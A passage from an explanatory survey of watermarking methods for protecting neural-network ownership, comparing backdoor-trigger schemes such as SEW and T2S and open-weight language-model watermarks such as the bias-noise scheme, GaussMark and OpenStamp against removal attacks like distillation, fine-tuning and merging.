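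None of the 11 watermarks survived every attack. Removing them lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on ImageNet. No single attack removed all the watermarks, but combinations of attacks did. The watermark that used abstract pictures was among the easiest to defeat on CIFAR-10, where lightly processing each image before classifying it was enough, but this didn't work on ImageNet.

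Reading the watermark from outputs did not generally protect it from removal in this comparison. On ImageNet, the white-box watermarks were the quickest to remove, but on CIFAR-10 the order was less clear. Almost all watermarks of both kinds failed when the attacker trained a new model on the watermarked model's outputs. The version of this attack that needed the fewest resources started from a model already trained for another purpose. It took about 40% of the normal training time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet, and needed about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 but at least 500,000 for ImageNet. Collecting that many images is an obstacle for many thieves, even though the images don't need labels.

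### SEW and the problem of spare keys

*SEW*, published in February 2026, addresses attacks that reconstruct the trigger. A network that has learned to react to a small patch of coloured pixels will usually react to many similar patches too. An attacker therefore needs to find only an approximation of the owner's patch, and can use it to train the model to ignore all of these patches, including the owner's.

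The new element in SEW is a set of cover images, which carry a slightly noisy version of the patch and keep their correct labels. The owner trains the model on these along with images that carry the exact patch and the secret label, so the model learns to react only to the exact patch. If the noise is too weak, the model can't distinguish the two patches, and in one test the watermark worked only 53% of the time. If it is too strong, training on the cover images has no useful effect. The training program adjusts the noise every 100 steps, aiming for the level at which the model rates two labels about equally likely. This adds about 1.5% to the training time.

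The paper measures precision by the most random noise a trigger can take before it stops working. For a 6 × 6 pixel patch on CIFAR-10, SEW lowered this limit from 0.357 to 0.036. The patch has 108 numbers, so reducing the limit tenfold shrinks the volume of working patches around the original by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁷.

The table compares five watermarks on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show the share of triggers that still matched after Dehydra, MOTH and FeatureRE, attacks that try to reconstruct the trigger.

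| Watermark | Noise tolerated | Dehydra | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch without cover images | 0.357 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Patch with cover images (SEW) | 0.036 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 0.037 | 4.3% | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| Abstract pictures (Adi and colleagues) | 0.066 | 14.7% | 76.3% | 97.0% |
| Exponentially weighted training | 0.114 | 88.7% | 62.7% | 97.7% |

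The first two rows are strong evidence that cover images work, since the patch and the rest of the training are the same. The other rows count against the paper's explanation, because the invisible pattern tolerates almost exactly as little noise as SEW, yet Dehydra removed it nearly completely. Exponential weighting tolerates three times as much noise and survived Dehydra well. The paper acknowledges that other factors also affect robustness. Random noise may also be a poor measure of what an attacker can find, because an attacker searches for working patches instead of sampling them at random.

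SEW also survived fine-tuning and pruning until the attacks had badly damaged the model. Neural Cleanse, an older method of reconstructing triggers, found nothing that resembled the patch. In tests on text, the trigger was the phrase "I love watermarking". BERT and a smaller network, both used to classify film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic, recognised it every time with little loss of accuracy.

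A precise trigger is also fragile, because a thief can spoil the patch by adding noise to every incoming image before it reaches the model. At a noise level of 0.05, only 15% of the triggers still worked, but the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 63%. The paper considers this trade-off acceptable because few customers would pay for a model that inaccurate.

SEW's tests don't include copying a model by training another one on its answers. The paper argues that a thief with enough data and computing power to do this would sooner train a model independently. This is reasonable for open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify with few resources. But Lukas's team found copying to be the most effective kind of attack, and starting from an existing model meant it took far fewer resources than the argument assumes.

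### What distillation can carry over

A white-box watermark that has no effect on the outputs cannot survive distillation. In practice, white-box watermarks change the outputs slightly, but they are not designed to encode the message in those changes.

A backdoor watermark changes the function the model computes, so it has a chance of surviving distillation. But the thief never queries the model with the trigger images. If the model has learned the triggers as a separate skill, with features that ordinary images don't activate, its outputs on ordinary images reveal nothing about them. To survive, the watermark has to affect how the model processes ordinary images, or at least share the features the model uses for them.

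That can lower accuracy. In *SEW*'s comparison, a 2023 design that tries to resist copying by making the model especially confident about its triggers lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.9% to 19.4% on TinyImageNet. Better settings might have avoided the large drop on TinyImageNet, but few owners would accept even the smaller drop on CIFAR-10.

### T2S: rehearsing the theft

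*T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a design that reduces this drawback by simulating the theft during training. The owner trains a stand-in for the thief's copy alongside the real model. Whenever the stand-in fails to pick up the watermark, the training program adjusts the real model so that training on its ordinary answers transfers the watermark more effectively.

In each round, the copy with weights S takes one step towards imitating the owner's model, which has weights T:

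S′ = S − λ · ∂L_copy(S, T)/∂S,

where λ is the step size and L_copy measures how far their outputs differ on ordinary images. The program then adjusts T to lower

L_mark(S′) + α · L_task(T).

L_mark is the copy's error on the triggers, L_task is the error of the owner's model on its normal task, and α sets how much accuracy counts. The owner's weights affect L_mark only indirectly, through S′, which depends on T.

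For example, if a model has a single weight and L_copy is ½(S − T)², with S = 0, T = 1 and λ = 0.1, the copy moves to S′ = 0.1. If T had been 2, the copy would have moved to 0.2. So if the triggers need a larger S′, the program can calculate how much to raise T. An earlier design also simulated the theft but used the result to adjust the trigger images, whereas T2S keeps the triggers fixed and changes the model.

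For CIFAR-10, the triggers were 500 pictures of trucks, all labeled "frog", each with an added pattern computed from typical truck features. Because the triggers share one label, the random-label formula doesn't apply, so Mei and colleagues measured false matches instead. Unmarked models labeled only 0.3% of the triggers "frog". Accuracy was 89.5% with the watermark and 90.1% without it.

They then copied the models with 50,000 queries. The table shows the share of triggers that still worked in the copies. A thief can learn more from a service that returns a probability for every class than from one that returns only the top label.

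| Watermark | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 1.2% | 0% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Entangled features (2021) | 15.0% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| Earlier rehearsal design | 89.6% | 72.4% | 92.7% | 34.8% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 68.7% |

Rehearsal accounts for most of this resistance. When Mei's team left it out, copying largely removed the watermark with each of the three kinds of trigger they tried. With rehearsal, copies with a different architecture also kept most of the watermark, from 80.5% in a small transformer to almost 100% in another convolutional network. Copying the copy, storing its weights at lower precision and pruning it removed little of the watermark until accuracy fell.

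The weakest result in the table, 68.7%, is still far above the false-match rate, and that copy was only about 59% accurate, compared with 70% for the owner's model. A thief with correctly labelled data does better. When Mei's team trained a smaller network on both the model's answers and the true labels, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.2%, slightly above the original's, while the share of working triggers fell to 73.9% and varied widely between runs. They acknowledge that learning from true labels weakens the watermark. They also found that lowering α strengthens the watermark but reduces accuracy, and that the method fails to converge if the owner skips the ordinary training beforehand.

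The thief considered in T2S knows that the model contains a watermark but not what form it takes. A better-informed thief could copy the model and then try to reconstruct the trigger from the copy, the kind of attack SEW was built to withstand. An owner would want both defences, but they may be hard to combine because SEW confines the watermark to one exact pattern, while T2S has to spread it through the model's answers to ordinary images so that a copy can learn it without being trained on the pattern.

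## A language-model watermark proved hard to remove

SEW and T2S have been shown to resist only the attacks tested on them, so a new attack might succeed. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) proved that a whole class of attacks must fail. The proof assumes that the attacker lacks certain knowledge of the original model, which attackers often have in practice.

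This watermark is for language models whose weights anyone can download. It is meant to let the owner recognise both text the model wrote and copies of the model. A chatbot service can mark its text by changing how it picks each word, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can switch that step off, so the mark has to be in the weights. Any long enough passage of the model's text can be used to detect the mark, so it doesn't need a trigger set as a backdoor watermark does.

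### Noise on the score of every token

A language model writes one token at a time. Its last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score ℓ, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^ℓᵢ / Σ e^ℓⱼ.

Part of each score depends on the text so far, and the rest is the token's bias, a fixed number that the layer adds. To embed the watermark, the owner draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. The list of these random numbers, Δ, is the secret key.

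Suppose a model gives "cat" and "dog" each a 50% chance of being the next word, and the key holds 0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog". The watermark changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, which raises the average key value of the chosen word from 0 to 0.23. Predictable text carries very little of the watermark. If the model had given "dog" a 99% chance, the watermark would lower that only to 97% and raise the average key value by less than 0.02.

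To check a passage, the owner adds up the key values of all the different tokens in it. Each token counts only once, because a token with a high key value that appeared twenty times would otherwise dominate the total. In text unrelated to the key, the values mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of about ε√T for T different tokens. If the marked model always chose among many equally likely tokens, the average key value would be about ε², and the total about ε²T. The signal would then exceed the remainder by a factor of ε√T, which grows with the square root of the length, as in the spread-spectrum watermarks. For 80 different tokens and an ε of 0.5, the factor is 4.5. Real text is more predictable than this assumes, so the actual signal is weaker.

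The owner can also read the watermark from the weights, by subtracting the original biases w* from those of the suspect model, c, and computing

(c − w*) · Δ.

For an untouched copy, the difference is Δ and the score is about ε²n, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The suspect model counts as marked if its score is at least τε²n, where τ is a fixed fraction, and its biases are not too far from the released ones.

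Reordering neurons defeats most of the white-box watermarks described earlier, but not this one. Each output bias belongs to a particular token, so a thief who swaps two biases without relabelling the tokens makes the model write the wrong words. The owner can undo any relabelling by checking which word each output produces.

### The removal game

Christ and colleagues define removal as a game. The owner draws a secret key and uses it to add the watermark to an original model. The attacker receives the marked model, without the key or the original, and returns a modified version. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the modified version is still good enough. The watermark is unremovable if every efficient attacker's chance of winning is negligible, which means it shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of n as n grows.

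The definition of "good enough" matters a great deal. For the proof, Christ and colleagues measure the loss of quality by the straight-line distance between the attacker's biases and the original ones. Their theorem covers attackers who stay within a distance of

εn / √(log n)

of the original. It assumes that, for someone who has seen only the marked model, the original biases follow a normal distribution centred on the marked ones, with standard deviation ε.

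### Why a blind change misses the watermark

The proof can be pictured by treating each set of n biases as a point in n-dimensional space. The original and released models are two points about ε√n apart. The detector's boundary lies between them, perpendicular to the line joining them, and every point on the released model's side counts as marked. The shortest path across the boundary is straight towards the original, but the attacker doesn't know that direction.

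In a space of many dimensions, almost any direction the attacker picks is nearly perpendicular to v, the secret step back to the original biases. Moving the biases by a vector u of length L changes the score by u·v. Because v is random from the attacker's point of view, this change averages zero and has a standard deviation of only εL. The score to overcome is about ε²n, so a typical change can match it only when L reaches about εn. Dividing that length by √(log n) allows for unusually lucky attackers.

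For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, embedding the watermark moves the biases by about ε√50,000, or 224ε. The theorem's limit, using a base-2 logarithm, is about 12,650ε, which is 57 times as far. The table compares several changes.

| Change to the biases | Total distance moved | Typical change per bias | Typical change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise as strong as the watermark | 224ε | ε | 0.4% |
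| Random noise five times as strong | 1,118ε | 5ε | 2.2% |
| Random change at the theorem's limit | 12,650ε | 57ε | 25% |
| Straight back to the original | 224ε | ε | 100% |

The first and last rows are the same distance. All the protection comes from hiding the direction.

### Why the factor of 57 overstates the protection

The theorem applies as n grows without limit, and it omits constant factors that matter when n is 50,000. With τ at one half, an attacker who moved 12,650ε in a random direction would still cross the boundary about 2% of the time.

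Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the biases can move far without making the model worse. Adding the same number to every bias leaves all the probabilities unchanged, since the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A thief could therefore shift the biases by any distance and disrupt the watermark reading from the weights without affecting the model's output. The owner can correct for this by subtracting the average from each set of biases before comparing them.

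The main reason is that the factor of 57 applies only to an owner who can inspect the weights. An owner who has only a passage of text sees the key values of just the tokens in it, perhaps 100 out of 50,000, and the square root of 100 is only 10.

Christ and colleagues admit that the guarantee is weak for short texts. They put the chance of missing the watermark at no more than about e^(−ε⁴T), where T is again the number of different tokens. With an ε of 0.3, this bound becomes informative at around 125 different tokens, but most of the responses in their experiments had fewer than 100. At 100 tokens, the detector could miss up to 44% of marked texts and still satisfy the bound. This simplified formula also leaves out constants that weaken the guarantee further. The detector may do much better than the bound, but the evidence for that would have to come from experiments rather than the proof.

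### Tests on two OPT models

The experiments used two language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, which have 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens, and another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rated the results out of 100. Unwatermarked text from the smaller model scored about 60.

With an ε of at least 0.5, the detector recognised at least 80% of the smaller model's marked responses, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% or 5% of unmarked text. A simpler detector that counted tokens with positive key values, ignoring the size of those values, did noticeably worse. The figures exclude responses with fewer than 20 different tokens.

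To test removal, Christ and colleagues added fresh random noise to the biases of the larger model, at one, two and five times the strength of the watermark.

| Noise added | Detection | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × ε | Above 80% when ε is at least 0.6 | Best of the three |
| 2 × ε | Still at least 50% when ε is 1 | Falls to 0 when ε is 1 |
| 5 × ε | Mostly fails at high ε | Nearly 0 when ε is at least 0.6 |

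At the highest noise level, the model repeated itself so much that most responses had fewer than 20 different tokens, too few to check for the watermark. The watermark disappears from the text at a far lower noise level than the factor of 57 suggests, but the text is already worthless at that level.

These results support the proof's central idea, that blind changes ruin the model before they remove the watermark. They don't test an attacker who has some idea where the original lies, as a thief usually will, because random noise uses no such information.

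### What the attacker must not know

The assumption about the attacker's uncertainty is reasonable if the attacker starts with no expectations about the original biases. The released biases are the original ones plus noise, so the originals could lie in any direction from them, at a distance set by the noise.

Any prior knowledge about the original biases shifts the attacker's best guess. Suppose the output biases of unmarked models are usually scattered around zero with standard deviation s. The best guess for each original bias is the released value multiplied by s²/(s² + ε²). If s equals ε, the best guess is half of each released bias. Halving the biases removes about half the watermark's score and, on average, brings the model closer to the original, which improves its quality.

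If the original model is public, an attacker can subtract it from the marked model to get the whole key, then remove the watermark. The OPT models are public, which doesn't matter for an experiment but means the scheme couldn't protect them. An owner can use it only for a model that has never been public without the watermark.

Ordinary writing also contains information about the original. A bias acts the same way in every context. With an ε of 0.8, it multiplies the odds of a token whose key value is one standard deviation above zero by about 2.2. Comparing the model's text with human text on the same subjects can therefore reveal which words the model overuses. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) raise this objection in *OpenStamp*, noting that earlier researchers had reverse-engineered watermarks that always favour the same tokens.

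Like the definition by Adi's team, the theorem can't cover an attacker who can train an equally good model. It excludes such an attacker by assuming that attackers are uncertain about what high-quality text looks like. The proof can't establish how uncertain real attackers are, which is an empirical question.

### A layer that most models lack

The most damaging objection, raised by Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *OpenMarkX*, is that many open models have no output biases, which is where Christ and colleagues put the noise. The standard software library for running such models defines the last layers of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, three widely used families, without biases.

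To use the scheme on one of these, the owner has to add biases that the architecture doesn't normally include. Anyone who looks at the model can see them. The original biases were all zero, so deleting the new ones restores the unmarked model exactly, with no training.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, had already made the same objection and concluded that the watermark isn't durable on current architectures. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose main assumption fails when an attacker knows that the original biases were zero and so has no uncertainty about them. That is the case for most of the models an owner might want to protect.

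An owner who designs a new architecture could include output biases from the start and train them normally. The thief would then not know the original values, but could still use the information in ordinary text.

### Changes outside the biases

The proof for reading the watermark from text covers only attackers who change nothing but the model's biases. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who could remove the watermark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn how to remove it by changing only the biases. They leave a formal version of this argument to future work.

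The proof for text also requires that, at a fixed fraction of positions in a passage, the model has many plausible tokens to choose from, with none much more likely than the others. It uses the approximation e^x ≈ 1 + x, which is accurate for small key values but not for larger ones. At x = 0.8, e^x is about 2.2, but the approximation gives 1.8.

Gloaguen and colleagues left the added biases in Llama-2-7B unchanged and fine-tuned the rest of the model on web text using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small add-on matrices. An owner with access to the weights would still have read the watermark perfectly. But the share of texts recognised fell from 98% to 94% after 500 training steps, and to 62% after 2,500, because the other layers had begun to compensate for the biases. When all the weights could change, detection fell to 24% after 500 steps.

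Fine-tuning didn't reduce the quality of the text. Gloaguen and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. It was 7.5 before fine-tuning and 7.1 after the 500 full steps. An unremovable watermark is supposed to rule out this outcome, though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### GaussMark: noise in an existing layer

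*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) avoids the missing-bias problem by adding normally distributed noise to the model's existing weights, usually in one feed-forward layer. Nothing looks out of place, and a thief can't delete the layer without breaking the model. As with the bias watermark, a thief who has the original weights can find the noise by subtracting them.

The noise no longer corresponds to particular tokens, so the owner can't add up key values. Instead, the owner computes the gradient g of the text's log-probability, which shows how to change each weight to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, the secret noise ξ should point slightly in that direction. The test score is

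ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖g‖ the length of the gradient. With only two weights, noise of (0.02, −0.01), a gradient of (3, −4) and a σ of 0.015, the score is 0.10/(0.015 · 5), or 1.33. Unrelated text would score at least that high about 9% of the time. A real layer has millions of weights, and the score grows with the length of the text.

The same test applied to output biases would be similar to the bias watermark's own detector. The gradient for a token's bias is the number of times the token appears minus the number expected from the model's probabilities. Gloaguen and colleagues accordingly describe GaussMark as a generalisation of the earlier scheme.

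GaussMark's great advantage is that its false-positive rate is known exactly. If a text doesn't depend on the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution regardless of the text's author or subject. The owner can therefore calculate the chance of a false accusation without testing the detector on sample texts. Block and colleagues prove that the test is valid and, for a simplified model, that it is sensitive, but they have no comparable result for removal.

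The noise barely affected quality in tests. Llama-3.1-8B solved 61.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with the watermark and 63.0% without it, while two other models did slightly better with it. Checking 1,000 tokens for the watermark took less than a second. Detection generally needs longer texts than some rival methods do, and it requires the model's weights.

Gloaguen and colleagues compared both watermarks on Llama-2-7B. The table gives the share of texts recognised as watermarked at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text, so a detector that guessed at random would score about 5%.

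| Change to the model | Bias watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Merged half and half with the original | 93% | 68% |
| Merged, with the original strongly dominant | 35% | 10% |
| All weights fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 48% |
| All weights fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 23% | 29% |
| All weights fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 51% | 66% |

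Developers often merge two models, combining their weights, to combine their skills. The bias watermark withstands merging better than GaussMark because the original model's biases are zero, so merging only scales the key values down. In the half-and-half merge, they keep 71% of their size. GaussMark does better under full fine-tuning, although neither watermark is reliable after it. Each figure comes from 100 texts, so the gap after 2,500 steps on web text could be chance, but the gap after 500 steps is too large for that.

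### OpenStamp's comparison

OpenStamp, from August 2026, puts the watermark in the unembedding matrix, the table of weights that every language model uses to turn its last activations into token scores. The owner sorts contexts by meaning into 254 groups and gives each group its own secret list of favoured tokens, containing a quarter of the vocabulary. A small change to the matrix then raises the scores of the tokens on the current context's list. Because the favoured tokens vary with the subject, counting which words the model overuses reveals much less about the watermark than it would if the model always favoured the same tokens.

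To check a text, the owner compares how likely it is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. OpenStamp therefore requires the original to stay private, and Bakshi and colleagues state that the method doesn't work for models whose weights are already public. They released marked versions of four popular open models, but these can serve only as demonstrations because the originals are public.

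OpenStamp was compared with both earlier watermarks on Llama-2-7B, using an ε of 0.8 for the biases. The detection threshold flags only 1% of unmarked text as watermarked.

| Test | Bias watermark | GaussMark | OpenStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| News text, unmodified model | 99.4% | 84.6% | 99.8% |
| News text, weights stored in 4 bits | 99.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| News text, weights stored in 8 bits | 99.3% | 84.2% | 100% |
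| News text after instruction tuning | 96.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Answers to instructions after the same tuning | 70.7% | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| News text reworded by another model | 72.4% | 55.0% | 90.7% |

Storing the weights at lower precision harms none of the three. GaussMark's best result in these tests, 85.4%, came from the 4-bit model, but it is within a percentage point of the unmodified model's result.

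Developers routinely use instruction tuning to train models to follow requests. After this tuning, the OpenStamp watermark remained perfectly detectable in news text. In the model's answers to requests, the bias watermark did slightly better on Llama, but its result varied by about ten points between runs, so the two were effectively tied. On Mistral-7B, the bias watermark's lead was larger, at 58.9% to 45.4%, but again with wide variation.

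This test favors some watermarks over others because Bakshi and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention and feed-forward layers. GaussMark's noise is in a feed-forward layer, so the training directly changed the kind of weights that carry it, but it left the biases and OpenStamp's unembedding matrix unchanged. When they also trained the unembedding matrix, on about 60 million tokens of web text, all the watermarks weakened, though OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect.

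OpenStamp's lead also comes partly from its detection method, a likelihood comparison. Bakshi and colleagues applied this method to texts from the other two schemes, with a stricter threshold of 0.1%. On Llama-2-7B, detection rose from 73.7% to 92.2% for GaussMark and from 96.6% to 100% for the bias watermark. But the owner loses GaussMark's exact false-positive rate, because the comparison's typical values vary with the kind of unmarked text.

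OpenStamp has no proof that its watermark is unremovable. To support the claim that removal takes a lot of training, Bakshi and colleagues replaced the whole unembedding matrix with random numbers and retrained it. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked version. But a thief has no reason to discard a working matrix instead of fine-tuning from it, so the fine-tuning results are better evidence of how much training removal would likely take.

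### Training a watermark to survive changes

Fine-tuning on ordinary text trains the model on thousands of examples without the watermark. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama-3-8B on ordinary text, the watermark became almost undetectable. Fine-tuning on text that already carried the watermark preserved it.

One response is to start with a stronger signal, which *MarkTune* (2025) does by training the weights to make the watermark more detectable without lowering text quality. After 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, its watermark remained substantially detectable, unlike GaussMark's. It didn't clearly fade more slowly than GaussMark's, so most of its advantage came from the stronger start.

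Other designs simulate the changes during training, much as T2S simulates copying. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate the output of a text watermark that is normally added during generation. At each training step, they merge the current model with the unmarked original in random proportions, then adjust the current model so that the merged one carries the watermark too.

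With one common merging method, rehearsal raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, compared with the same watermark trained without it. The two were about equally detectable before merging, at 98.0% and 98.7% on English text, so the gain isn't just the result of a stronger signal. Fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the subject or language a model had been fine-tuned on, such as mathematics or German. But when Scharff and colleagues merged a model fine-tuned on mathematics with one fine-tuned on German, the watermark was always easier to detect in the merged model than in either original.

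Xue and colleagues simulate fine-tuning more directly during training. Their method estimates which small change to the weights would weaken the watermark most, then trains the model to keep the watermark despite that change. It also trains the detector together with the model, so that the detector is matched to the pattern the model has learned. With the detection threshold set so that 5% of unmarked text is wrongly flagged, the watermark was detectable in 70% of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning, compared with at most 48% for the earlier methods they tested. After 1,500 steps, the figures were 37% and 23%.
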